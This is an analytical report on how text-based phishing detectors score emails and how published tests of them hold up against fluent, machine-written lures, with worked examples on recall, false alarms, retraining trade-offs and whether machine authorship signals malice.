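A text-based detector cleans the text, splits it into words, turns the words into numbers, combines the numbers into a score and compares the score with a threshold. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the early steps with a phishing email about a supposed payment request from the travel company Expedia. The email misspelt "settlement" as "settlment" and ran two words together in "apayment".

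The program replaced the web address with the word "link", changed all the text to lower case, and removed punctuation and numbers, including the amount of money. It dropped very common words such as "and" and "from", split "apayment" into two words, and corrected the spelling of "settlment". Twenty ordinary words remained, including "payment", "request", "charge" and "bank".

Criminals sometimes misspell or join words deliberately, because a detector trained on "payment" may have no information about "apayment". Correcting the spelling recovers the word but also deletes the evidence that the sender wrote badly. Kulal and colleagues' results on later emails are mixed, though they conclude that the extra steps consistently helped. Across 15 combinations of number scheme and algorithm, the steps raised F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, in nine cases and lowered it in six, including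 the combination that had done best without them.

### Weighted word counts

The simplest way to turn words into numbers is to count them. Raw counts give too much weight to words that appear everywhere, so many detectors use TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In the version that Kulal and colleagues use, the value of a word w in an email e is

TF-IDF(w, e) = log(1 + n) × log(N / N_w)

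where n is the number of times w appears in e, N is the number of emails in the collection, and N_w is the number of those emails that contain w.

Suppose an email in a collection of 10,000 uses "verify" and "account" twice each. If 100 of the emails contain "verify", its value is log 3 × log 100, or about 5.1 with natural logarithms. If 2,500 contain "account", its value is about 1.5. A word that appears in every email has a value of zero. Detectors can treat short phrases the same way, so "verify your account" can have its own value.

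TF-IDF measures how distinctive a word is, not whether it points to phishing. A colleague's unusual surname also gets a high value. The connection with phishing comes from the next step, which in many detectors is logistic regression. It multiplies each value x by a weight w and adds the results to a starting number b, called the intercept:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

It then converts the score z into a probability between 0 and 1:

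probability of phishing = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. During training, the program adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels on the example emails as closely as possible. The usual threshold is 50%, but whoever runs the filter can change it.

Naive Bayes, another common method, classifies an email by how often its words appear in phishing and in legitimate email. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, used both methods to see which words mattered in a sample of 200 emails. Terms such as "urgent" and "royal family" gave older phishing high scores. After a language model reworded the emails, they contained terms such as "confirmation" and "account update", which are common in legitimate email.

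A word's effect in Naive Bayes also depends on the mix of emails in the training data. Suppose "urgent" appears in 20% of phishing emails and 2% of legitimate ones. An email containing the word has a 91% chance of being phishing if half the emails in the collection are phishing, but a 17% chance if only 2% are.

### One request, two scores

This example uses four invented weights, which are enough to show the effect of fluent writing, though real detectors may have thousands. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). Both lures tell the payroll clerk to log in through a link before the end of the day.

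| | Weight | Clumsy lure | Fluent lure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Intercept | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Misspelling | +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Stock phrase | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Urgency | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Link | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Score | | 1.2 | −1.5 |
| Probability of phishing | | 77% | 18% |

At a threshold of 50%, the detector flags the clumsily written phishing email and passes the fluent one, although both contain the same request, deadline and link. It relies on writing style learned from past phishing emails, which for years was a useful proxy for the sender's intent.

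A legitimate payroll reminder with a deadline and a link would also score 18%, because none of the four features separates a legitimate request from a fluent fraudulent one. Lowering the threshold to 15% would catch the fluent lure but also flag every such reminder. Retraining on fluent lures would probably shift weight from misspellings to urgency and links, and so flag many legitimate reminders too.

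### Style features

Some detectors mainly measure an email's writing style rather than its topic. They may count misspellings, punctuation marks and words that convey urgency, or calculate average word and sentence length. Readability formulas combine such measurements into an estimate of how much schooling a reader needs to understand the email.

Eze and Shamir (2024), in *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks*, used a program called UDAT, which takes 297 measurements of a text. It gives the most weight to the measurements that differ most between labelled groups of emails, then finds the labelled emails that a new one most resembles. Whether such a program detects phishing or authorship depends on how the emails are labelled.

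A detector that relies on writing style may work better on scams about new subjects than one that counts words, but style is the part of an email that a language model changes most easily.

### Fine-tuned transformers

Word counts ignore context, so "account" gets the same value in "your account is suspended" as in "on account of the weather". Word2Vec, which Kulal and colleagues also tested, improves on this by giving each word 100 numbers based on the words that usually appear near it, so "bill" and "invoice" should get similar numbers. But the detector averages these numbers over the whole email, which loses the word order.

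A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, represents each word as numbers and adjusts them according to the other words in the message. Developers fine-tune a transformer already trained on a large body of general text by training it further on labelled emails. The resulting detector can recognise two demands for a password as similar even if they share few words.

Filters have to process every incoming message quickly, and large transformers are slow. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a compact transformer called MobileBERT, then trained a smaller network to imitate its output, a technique called distillation. The resulting detector had 4.5 million parameters and ran 80–95% faster than the larger transformers they compared it with.

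A detector that uses context can still learn a shortcut. Every legitimate email in Kulal and colleagues' training data came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, while the phishing emails dated from 2005 to 2014. A detector could do well on this data partly by recognising Enron's office correspondence. If most of the phishing examples are also badly written, a transformer can learn to rely on bad writing just as a simpler detector would.

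### Language models as judges

A company can also give an email to a general-purpose language model and ask whether it is phishing. This needs no labelled examples, and the model can give reasons. In *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), several models examined an email that posed as a Facebook login alert. Google's Gemma 2 flagged a generic greeting, urgency, poor grammar and inconsistent formatting. Meta's Llama 3.1 flagged a sender address that didn't match Facebook and a hidden image with a suspicious address.

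Fluent writing would have removed the poor grammar, but not the mismatched address. Gemma 2 treated the greeting, "Hi phishing@pot", as a sign of fraud, but the name was probably a placeholder added by the maintainers of Phishing Pot, a public collection of emails caught by decoy mailboxes.

A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict, so changing the wording and checking whether the verdict changes is more informative. Afane and colleagues show Llama 3's verdicts on three phishing emails before and after rewording. It flagged all three originals, including a warning about a nearly full mailbox, which its explanation described as creating urgency and panic. After rewording, it classified two of them as legitimate, with explanations that cited the absence of urgency. One of those two explanations also mentioned that the sender's address didn't look official.

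Three emails can only illustrate the problem. Afane and colleagues had also asked for rewordings that would evade detection, so the missing urgency shows that an attacker can remove this cue, not that a language model removes it by default. Newer models may depend less on wording when classifying emails. In the 2026 revision of *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray found that rewriting emails reduced the accuracy of the older Qwen 2.5 but not of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

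Another design uses language models only to answer fixed questions about an email, such as whether it appeals to authority. Nahmias and colleagues, whose work Eskandarian and colleagues describe, converted these answers into numbers and passed them to a simple classifier. They trained it on traditional phishing and legitimate email, but it also recognised most of the machine-written spear phishing in their test. This suggests that a detector trained on older phishing can also recognise machine-written phishing if it measures how an email tries to persuade the reader instead of how well it is written.

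### Matching copies of the same email

Filters also compare emails with one another. If hundreds of nearly identical emails arrive from outside within a few minutes, the filter can hold them all. It can also hold a new email that matches one an employee has reported. This method doesn't depend on what phishing usually looks like.

A filter can measure how similar two emails are by breaking each into overlapping three-word sequences, then dividing the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across both. A 100-word email has 98 sequences. If a script changes one word in the middle, such as a name, three sequences change and the similarity is 95 / 101, or 94%. If a language model rewrites the email at the same length and only ten sequences survive, the similarity falls to 10 / 186, or 5%.

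Eze and Shamir warn that attackers can defeat this kind of matching by using a language model to send every recipient a different email. Barracuda adds that attackers appear to be testing different wordings to see which ones get past filters and attract clicks. A similar problem affects malicious files. According to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*, security teams now see thousands of identifying details that never recur, which makes lists of known threats less useful.

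A filter could instead compare the numbers a transformer uses to represent each email's meaning, which should be similar for reworded versions of one message. But legitimate password notices from different companies also have similar meanings, so the filter would need more evidence before blocking a group of similar emails.

### Which cues disappear

Attackers need some of the cues that text-based detectors use more than others. Misspellings add nothing to most scams, but an attacker can't steal a password by email without getting the recipient to do something.

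| Cue | Why it appears in phishing | Effect of machine writing |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors and awkward grammar | Senders write carelessly or in a second language | Fluency removes them |
| Repeated wording | Senders reuse templates | Variation removes it |
| A request | The recipient has to do something | It remains, though it may be less direct |
| A reason to act | The recipient needs a motive | It remains, but need not be urgent |
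| A route for money or credentials | The attacker has to receive something | It remains, perhaps in a later message |

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a group of language models rated the writing as natural in about 51% of real spear-phishing emails and at least 99% of machine-written ones. These figures may overstate the gap, because the real emails were reported phishing, which probably includes too many clumsy examples, and language models may favour prose that resembles their own. Still, about half of the real emails were rated as natural, so a filter that relied on bad writing would have missed many lures before attackers had chatbots.

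Urgency is harder to classify. An attacker needs to give a reason to act, but it doesn't have to be a deadline. One of the machine-written lures that Eze and Shamir collected was a cheerful invitation to a workshop on pet care. But many attackers evidently still use urgency, since the machine-written emails in Barracuda's data were about as urgent as the rest.

Explicit demands still seem to help detectors. Among machine-written phishing emails that one detector, SecureNet, had caught, Chen and colleagues compared those that a second detector, PhishingV3, also caught with those it missed. Urgency was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the missed emails, depending on which of five language models had written them. Requests to log in were 17 to 34 points less common, and requests for information 17 to 28. A conversational tone made no significant difference. These results suggest that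 a fluent lure can still be detected if it asks openly for what the attacker wants, though the comparison doesn't prove that the missing demands caused the misses.

Programs can identify what an email asks for quite reliably. Toth and colleagues had two experts label 99 emails by the main action they requested, such as following a link, opening an attachment or replying. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' label in all five attempts for 97 of the emails, while a small version of Qwen 2.5 did so for 61. Simpler measurements can also help. Imperative verbs, which often express a request, were among the useful features in Teesside University's small study, *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*.

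A request alone doesn't show that an email is phishing. A third of Toth and colleagues' 99 emails were legitimate, and legitimate emails also ask people to open attachments and follow links. The first email in an attack may also lack such a request. Help Net Security reports that conversational attacks, in which the attacker asks for a reply or a routine business action, made up 18% of identified malicious emails in 2025. A detector that examines each message separately may have only a polite opening to assess. The sender and the destination of a link are often better evidence than the wording.

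### Is machine-written phishing closer to honest mail?

Eskandarian and colleagues compared legitimate emails with older phishing and with phishing from language models. They found that the machine-written lures were closer to the legitimate emails and described this as closeness in meaning. Their method measures something narrower. It represents each email as a list of TF-IDF values and calculates the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

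similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two emails' values for each word and adds up the results, so only shared words contribute. The bottom adjusts for the size of the lists. "Please settle this invoice" and "kindly pay the attached bill" would have a similarity of zero, although they mean nearly the same thing. The finding shows that machine-written lures use more of the vocabulary of honest mail, which is a problem for detectors based on word counts. This overlap in vocabulary doesn't establish that the lures mean the same as honest mail, or that a context-sensitive detector would misclassify them.

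Measurements of style support the opposite conclusion. Eze and Shamir generated 865 phishing emails with the DeepAI service and compared them with older collections. The table includes their results for office email from Enron and for "Nigerian" scam letters, which promise a large sum in return for a small payment or bank details.

| Average | Machine-written phishing | Scam letters | Enron email |
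|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Letters per word | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Words per sentence | 8.8 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Coleman–Liau readability (US school grade) | 13.9 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| Verbs | 10.7% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Numbers | 0.4% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Different words as a share of all words | 72% | 53% | 57% |

In every row, the scam letters are closer to the office email than the machine-written phishing is. In their review, Chen and colleagues write instead that machine-written phishing has sentence lengths closer to those of legitimate business writing. They cite Afane and colleagues, whose paper compares keywords and detection rates, not sentence lengths.

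Authorship is only one possible explanation for the differences in the table. In a sample of 100 machine-written emails, 84 asked the recipient to update or verify an account or reported suspicious activity. Such notices naturally give more instructions and mention fewer sums of money than a letter about a hidden fortune. The Enron emails are also more than twenty years old, and short emails repeat fewer words than long ones. A fairer test would compare human and machine versions of the same message, alongside legitimate emails from the same year.

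Legitimate email also changes when its senders use language models. Chen and colleagues scored emails for 21 pairs of persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority combined with friendliness. In human-written text, all 21 pairs were stronger in phishing than in legitimate email. In machine-written text, only two were still very slightly stronger in phishing, while 12 were slightly stronger in legitimate email.

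Part of the reason is that legitimate emails were also more persuasive when written by machine. The median friendliness score was 0.70 higher in machine-written phishing than in human-written phishing, and for legitimate email the difference was 0.81. The emails came from different public collections, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Still, a cue can stop working because legitimate senders have started using it, even if criminals use it as much as before.

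### New patterns in machine-written lures

Language models also have writing habits that a classifier can learn. Eze and Shamir identified emails from DeepAI partly by their long words, short sentences and varied vocabulary, although other models may write differently. Mimecast lists signs that are easier to see in malicious emails it examined, including "I hope this message finds you well", too many bullet points and long dashes.

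Vendors already use such patterns. *Combating AI-powered BEC attacks* (Dedenok, 2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky has trained its filter to recognise business email compromise written by language models.

Sublime Security, another email security company, calls signs of AI use "fleeting" and points out that most machine-written content is harmless. A phrase common in machine-written text may disappear when a developer releases a new model or an attacker edits the text. A detector that relies heavily on that phrase will then miss the new phishing emails and still flag honest people who use it.

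## Tests of detectors on machine-written phishing

Fluent writing removes cues that many detectors rely on, but published tests differ on how much this harms detection. Detectors miss many more lures in some tests, while in others they catch nearly all the machine-written lures but flag far more legitimate mail. Much of the difference comes from which emails researchers chose for testing.

### Later phishing and machine-written phishing

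Kulal and colleagues trained detectors on 24,000 phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and 96,000 legitimate emails from Enron. They tested the detectors on other phishing emails from the same years, on phishing emails from 2015 to 2024, and on 88 lures written by ChatGPT and Llama 3. The table covers two of the detectors, without the extra spelling correction and word splitting. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

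| | TF-IDF with logistic regression | Word2Vec with a neural network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall on phishing from 2005–2014 | 89% | 99% |
| Recall on phishing from 2015–2024 | 70% | 90% |
| Recall on machine-written lures | 67% | 98% |
| False positive rate, Enron email from the training period | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| False positive rate, later Enron email | 1.5% | 3.6% |

The logistic regression's recall fell 22 points on the machine-written lures, but it had already fallen 19 points on the later phishing in the second row, much of which predates ChatGPT. That leaves a difference of 3 points, and with only 88 lures, the true rate behind the 67% could lie between 57% and 76%. This test therefore gives no sign that machine-written lures were harder to catch than recent phishing in general.

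The neural network did better on the machine-written lures than on the later phishing. The lures may have been easy for it because Kulal and colleagues had asked for emails that posed as trusted American brands, an old theme in phishing. They kept only the 88 most realistic of about 300. The network's false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 3.6% on slightly later email from the same company. The test included no machine-written legitimate mail, so there is no false positive rate for the machine-written part.

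How the text is prepared can affect detection as much as who wrote the email. One of the other detectors labels an email according to the most similar emails in its training data. Using Word2Vec, it caught 82 of the 88 lures after basic cleaning, but only 41 after Kulal and colleagues added spelling correction and word splitting.

### Higher recall with more false alarms

Eskandarian and colleagues built two collections of 13,692 emails each, one of real emails and one with emails that commercial language models generated, mostly by rewording. They trained and tested several detectors on each collection and on both together. The table compares a simple neural network that reads an email in both directions with their compact detector, trained to imitate MobileBERT. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

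| Trained on | Tested on | Simple network: recall | Simple network: false positive rate | Compact detector: recall | Compact detector: false positive rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real | Real | 89% | 9% | 97% | 2% |
| Real | Generated | 97% | 39% | 98% | 18% |
| Generated | Real | 51% | 4% | 98% | 17% |
| Both | Both | 90% | 6% | 95% | 2% |

The generated collection included both lures and legitimate emails. Detectors trained on real mail had higher recall on this collection than on real mail, but the simple network also flagged 39% of the legitimate emails, so recall alone would overstate its performance. The detectors may have flagged emails for the new style itself. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower recall.

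This explains part of the conflict between studies. A change in style that raises all scores causes more false alarms, while one that lowers them all causes the detector to miss more lures. The detector may have become worse at separating phishing from legitimate mail in both cases, but a test that measures only recall will show only the missed lures.

When trained on generated emails alone, the four simpler networks caught only 45% to 63% of real phishing. The compact detector caught 98%, but it may have learned from real phishing indirectly, if its teacher, MobileBERT, had seen any during fine-tuning.

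Training on both collections brought the false positive rates back down. This is the best evidence here that retraining helps, but it probably overstates the benefit because the same models produced the generated emails in both the training and test data. Many of the generated emails were also rewordings of real ones, so unless the researchers kept each original and its rewordings on the same side of the split, a detector could have been trained on one version and tested on another.

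### How results vary between generating models

Chen and colleagues tested ten published detectors without retraining them. They summarised the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of phishing emails caught and missed, and FP and TN are the numbers of legitimate emails flagged and passed. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The score also depends on the share of emails that are phishing. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.94 if half the emails are phishing, but 0.79 if 2% are.

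Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written than on human-written email. The best one, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Chen and colleagues caution that the two sets of email came from different collections, so machine writing alone may not explain the fall.

Their comparison between language models is cleaner because they kept the prompts and procedure the same and changed only the model. SecureNet caught 7% of the lures from DeepSeek, while Teesside University's style classifier caught 88%. Yet both had an MCC of about 0.20, so neither would be much use as a filter for DeepSeek's lures. If half the emails in that test were phishing, the style classifier must have also flagged about 72% of the legitimate emails, while SecureNet flagged almost none.

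The style classifier was 96% accurate in its developers' test, but its MCC was between 0.15 and 0.23 for all six language models. Another detector, from *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, identified 98.96% of machine-written phishing in its developers' test, according to Eskandarian and colleagues. But its MCC ranged from 0.41 on lures from GPT-5.4 to a worse-than-guessing −0.15 on those from Ministral. Its developers designed it for email that appears to come from inside an organisation, so some drop in performance is understandable.

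Detection also depends on how a model rewords an email. Chen and colleagues used several methods to reword the same 1,600 phishing emails. SecureNet's MCC was 0.74 when the method mostly replaced words with synonyms and 0.46 when the model could rewrite more freely. A single recall figure for "machine-written phishing" therefore means little unless the researchers also name the model and describe how it produced the emails.

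### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model doesn't need to be trained on old phishing, so it might handle new wording better. Toth and colleagues had two models sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. The set contained 3,300 real emails and six machine-written variants of each.

Given only the subject and text, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 33 phishing emails as valid and flagged 398 valid emails as phishing. Qwen 2.5 passed 1,190 phishing emails and flagged 29 valid ones. If each category made up about a third of the set, Gemini missed 0.4% of the phishing and wrongly flagged 5% of the valid mail, while Qwen missed 15% and wrongly flagged 0.4%.

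Gemini looks much better in a test with equal amounts of phishing and valid mail than it would where phishing is rare. In a stream of one million emails with 1% phishing, its 5% false positive rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms, compared with at most 10,000 correct detections. Qwen would raise fewer than 4,000 false alarms but miss about 1,500 phishing emails. A company could use Gemini to flag emails for review, but couldn't let it delete them automatically.

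Rewording doesn't explain all of Qwen's mistakes. For 43 phishing emails, it passed all seven versions as valid, including the original.

When the models also received sender, link and attachment details, Gemini's errors fell to 13 missed phishing emails and 215 false alarms. Part of this improvement may come from how the data was made. A language model had invented many of the missing details, under a rule that gave phishing variants deceptive web addresses and allowed legitimate variants to have real ones. A detector that relied on this difference would do well in the test even if real attackers often broke the rule.

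### Tests of working filters

Everyday email filters check the sender and links as well as the text, so they may still catch phishing that a text-based detector misses. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested three of these filters on 63 lures from GPT-4o. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%.

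All three filters received the same lures, and the gap between Yahoo and the other two is too large to be due to chance. But these figures cover only machine-written lures, so they don't show whether authorship made a difference. A filter that blocked nearly everything from unfamiliar senders would do well on this test, but it would also raise many false alarms. If researchers send harmless test emails from a clean account, filters lack evidence that a real attack might provide, such as a link to a known fraudulent page.

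Afane and colleagues compared phishing emails before and after machine rewording. Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and simpler classifiers all detected the reworded emails less accurately. The originals came from the Nazario collection, which has been public for years, so a filter could match some of them to known phishing. Rewording by a person might have defeated such matching too. To isolate the effect of machine writing, researchers would need to have people reword the same emails and compare the results.

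### Why laboratory scores are too high

Published accuracy figures for phishing detectors are often above 98%. *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 papers to find out why, and found that most used a few email collections from the same set of eight. Most of the emails in these collections date from before 2010, and nearly all are in English. One email, in a collection that recent papers still use, offers the recipient a holiday and a Pentium PC.

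Several of the collections also label ordinary spam as phishing. *MeAJOR Corpus* (2025) gives the usual justification, that phishing is a type of spam and shares many of its characteristics. The difference matters for a mail filter because an unwanted holiday offer is much less dangerous than a fake login page. Some labels are mistakes. Toth and colleagues found that one "phishing" email from the Nazario collection was a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and that its six machine-written variants had inherited the wrong label.

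A more serious problem arises when phishing and legitimate mail come from different places and periods, as in Kulal and colleagues' training data. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) used 2,500 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, dating from 2015 onwards, and 2,500 legitimate emails from Enron. A detector could separate many of these by their references to online services that didn't exist in Enron's time.

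Duplicates also make a test easier. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, collects phishing emails that its members report. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) started with 3.8 million of these emails and kept 2.9 million after removing identical copies and incomplete emails. Near-copies are harder to remove. Eskandarian and colleagues collected 25,000 emails and discarded about 10,000 that were too similar to others. Suppose 40% of the phishing emails in a test have a near-copy in the training data, and a detector catches all of those but only 80% of the rest. Its measured recall will be 88%, although it would catch only 80% of new phishing emails.

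Generated emails can introduce the same fault. If one model writes every lure from one prompt, the lures may share an opening phrase or a layout, and a detector can learn to recognise this shared feature instead of the fraud. Random splitting then puts emails with the feature in both the training and test sets. Chen and colleagues' results for different language models show that such a detector's score may be a poor guide to how well it detects lures from another model.

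Many tests also contain roughly equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, which inflates precision. Eskandarian and colleagues' compact detector had 98% precision on the combined collection, where about 46% of emails were phishing. If only 1% were phishing, its precision would be about 37% with the same recall and false positive rate.

Pajola and colleagues measured the combined effect of some of these faults. Most of the detectors they rebuilt were nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same old collection, but did worse on other collections. The team then had a language model generate 16,616 new emails in three languages, half of them phishing and half legitimate. Toth and colleagues report that the accuracy of simpler detectors fell by up to 40 points on this set. A 40-point fall would take a detector from 99% to 59%, close to the 50% it could get by guessing.

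Because a model wrote both halves of the new set, no detector could do well just by flagging machine-written text. But the old collections were mostly in English, so part of the fall in performance may be due to language rather than authorship.

### What a sound test needs

The payroll clerk's employer could avoid most of these faults by testing a detector on its own mail. It would train the detector on email from before a certain date and test it only on later email, since a filter in use has to classify mail that arrives after its training. It would keep all versions of the same email together, in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by date would also show how much recall falls on recent human-written phishing, the right baseline for judging machine-written lures.

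The machine-written lures in the test should come from several models, including some whose output was not in the detector's training data. The legitimate mail should include emails that staff and suppliers wrote with a chatbot, and the company should measure the false positive rate for those emails separately. Otherwise it can't tell whether the detector has learned to recognise phishing or just machine writing.

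The sample also has to be large enough. If recall is about 80%, measuring it to within three percentage points takes roughly 680 lures, far more than the 63 and 88 in two of the tests above. Measuring a false positive rate of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 legitimate emails. The company can measure recall and the false positive rate separately, then calculate precision for the base rate in its own mail, so phishing doesn't have to make up 1% of the test set.

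Outside researchers can rarely test detectors on a company's real email, because organisations are reluctant to share private messages. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) instead provides a synthetic dataset of matched phishing and legitimate emails from a fictitious company. Matching prevents a detector from succeeding just by recognising where an email came from. However, synthetic emails can only approximate the variety of real office mail.

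### From the machine-written share to missed lures

Once a company knows its detector's recall on both kinds of lure, it can work out how the spread of machine writing would affect the number that get through. If *s* is the machine-written share of the malicious emails that reach the filter, then

overall recall = (1 − s) × recall on human-written lures + s × recall on machine-written lures

Suppose a company receives one million emails, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious. The filter catches 95% of the human-written lures and 80% of the machine-written ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate mail. These values are assumptions chosen for illustration. The number of missed lures is

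10,000 × (0.05 + 0.15s) = 500 + 1,500s

| Machine-written share (s) | Overall recall | Missed lures | Machine-written share of missed lures | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 95% | 500 | 0% | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 650 | 31% | 9,900 | 49% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 1,250 | 80% | 9,900 | 47% |
| 100% | 80% | 2,000 | 100% | 9,900 | 45% |

As the machine-written share rises from zero to 50%, the number of lures that reach staff grows two and a half times, but precision falls by only two points. Precision depends only on the emails the filter flags, and more than half of those are false alarms, whose number hasn't changed. A security team that monitored only precision would hardly notice the increase in missed lures, so it would have to look for them directly, for example by checking emails that employees report or by regularly sending test lures through the filter.

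The effect depends on the gap between the two recalls, and recall can be higher on machine-written lures. Kulal and colleagues' neural network caught 98% of those lures and 90% of later phishing. If those rates held in practice, the network would miss fewer lures as machine writing spread.

Legitimate mail needs a similar calculation. If *t* is the machine-written share of legitimate mail, then

overall false positive rate = (1 − t) × rate on human-written mail + t × rate on machine-written mail

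If 30% of legitimate mail is machine-written and the filter wrongly flags 5% of it, but still only 1% of the rest, the overall false-alarm rate is 2.2%. False alarms rise from 9,900 to 21,780, and with *s* at 10%, precision drops from 49% to 30%. A team would notice this change, although the filter misses no more lures than before.

### What retraining changes

Retraining doesn't alter *s*, which depends on the attackers. It is meant to raise recall on machine-written lures, but it may also lower recall on human-written ones and increase the false positive rate. Suppose it raises the first from 80% to 93%, lowers the second from 95% to 94% and increases the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%. The number of missed lures becomes

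10,000 × (0.06 + 0.01s) = 600 + 100s

| Machine-written share (s) | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining | Extra false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 500 | 600 | 4,950 |
| 10% | 650 | 610 | 4,950 |
| 50% | 1,250 | 650 | 4,950 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives s = 1/14, so with these numbers retraining reduces missed lures only if more than about 7% of all lures are machine-written. At 10%, the company catches 40 more lures and gets 4,950 more false alarms, or about 124 for each extra lure caught. At 50%, it gets about eight false alarms for each extra lure. Published estimates of the machine-written share range from about a tenth of malicious email to more than half of spam, so retraining could be worthwhile for one company and not for another.

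The calculation also assumes that the higher recall applies to whatever models attackers use next. If attackers switched to a model whose lures the retrained filter caught 80% of the time, the filter would miss 1,300 lures at a 50% share. That is 50 more than before retraining, and the extra false alarms would remain.

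## Whether machine authorship is a sign of malice

Retraining a phishing detector on machine-written lures can give a company thousands of extra false alarms. A simpler rule, blocking every email that a language model wrote or treating it as more suspicious, would avoid this problem only if honest people seldom used models for their correspondence. Many now do, and on some plausible figures a machine-written email is less likely than average to be malicious.

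### How much honest writing comes from models

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements. It estimates the share of each of four kinds of text that a model had written or substantially modified, using a method that works on whole collections rather than single documents.

| Kind of text | Data up to | Estimated share |
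|---|---|---:|
| Consumer complaints about US financial firms | August 2024 | 18% |
| Corporate press releases (two distribution services) | September 2024 | 16% and 24% |
| Job advertisements from small firms | October 2023 | 5–10% |
| United Nations press releases | September 2024 | 14% |

The method's errors explain little of this, since its estimates for text from before ChatGPT were only 1.5% for complaints and 2–3% for press releases. Growth slowed in late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people who wanted to use a model may already have been doing so, or that newer models may write text that is harder to recognise, in which case the later estimates are too low.

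None of these collections contains email. The machine-written share of email may be lower, because people may take more trouble over a complaint or a press release than over a two-line reply, and so be more likely to ask a model for help. It could also be higher, because the data is more than two years old and workplace use has grown since. In the 2026 DBIR, 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. "Regularly" means at least once every 15 days, for any purpose, so the 45% isn't a share of emails. If those employees send 45% of a company's email and have a model write between a tenth and a half of it, the machine-written share is between 4.5% and 22.5%. The 20% used in the next calculation is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured the actual share.

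### A perfect authorship detector

Suppose a company receives one million emails, of which 1% are malicious, and has a perfect detector of machine-written text. Suppose also that models wrote half of the malicious emails and 20% of the legitimate ones. The detector flags 5,000 malicious emails and 198,000 legitimate ones, so only 2.5% of the 203,000 flagged emails are malicious. If the company blocked them all, it would lose about 40 legitimate emails for each malicious one it stopped, and the other half of the malicious emails would still get through.

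If models wrote only 10% of the malicious emails, the detector would flag 1,000 of those and the same 198,000 legitimate ones. About 0.5% of the flagged emails would be malicious, half the base rate, compared with 1.1% of the emails that people wrote themselves. Machine authorship would then be slight evidence that an email is legitimate.

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the machine-written share of malicious mail and *t* the machine-written share of legitimate mail, then

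malicious share of machine-written mail = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × t)

This is higher than *b* only if *s* is greater than *t*, so machine authorship is a warning sign only if machine writing is more common in malicious mail than in legitimate mail. The table shows the result for a base rate of 1%.

| Machine-written share of malicious mail (s) | t = 5% | t = 20% | t = 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
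| 10% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 83% | 14.4% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Even the highest value, 14.4%, is far too low for automatic blocking. For a machine-written email to be more likely malicious than not, *s* would have to be over 99 times *t*. If attackers used models for every email, that would require honest senders to use them for no more than about 1% of theirs.

The published estimates don't settle whether *s* is greater than *t*. Barracuda's minimum of 51% for spam is well above 20%, but its minimum of 14% for business email compromise is below 20%, and would still be below it after correcting for emails the detector missed. Machine authorship could therefore be evidence that an email is spam and also weak evidence that it is not an attempt to redirect a payment.

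### Em dashes and other indirect signs

A real detector makes mistakes, which weaken the cue. With a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, the 2.5% in the example falls to 2.2%.

A single stylistic habit, such as the em dashes in Verizon's joke, is an even weaker sign of malice. Suppose em dashes appear in 30% of machine-written emails and 5% of human-written ones. If models wrote half of the malicious mail and 20% of the legitimate mail, 17.5% of malicious emails and 10% of legitimate ones would contain an em dash. An employee who took the joke as advice would suspect about 100,000 of the million emails, and 1.7% of those would be malicious.

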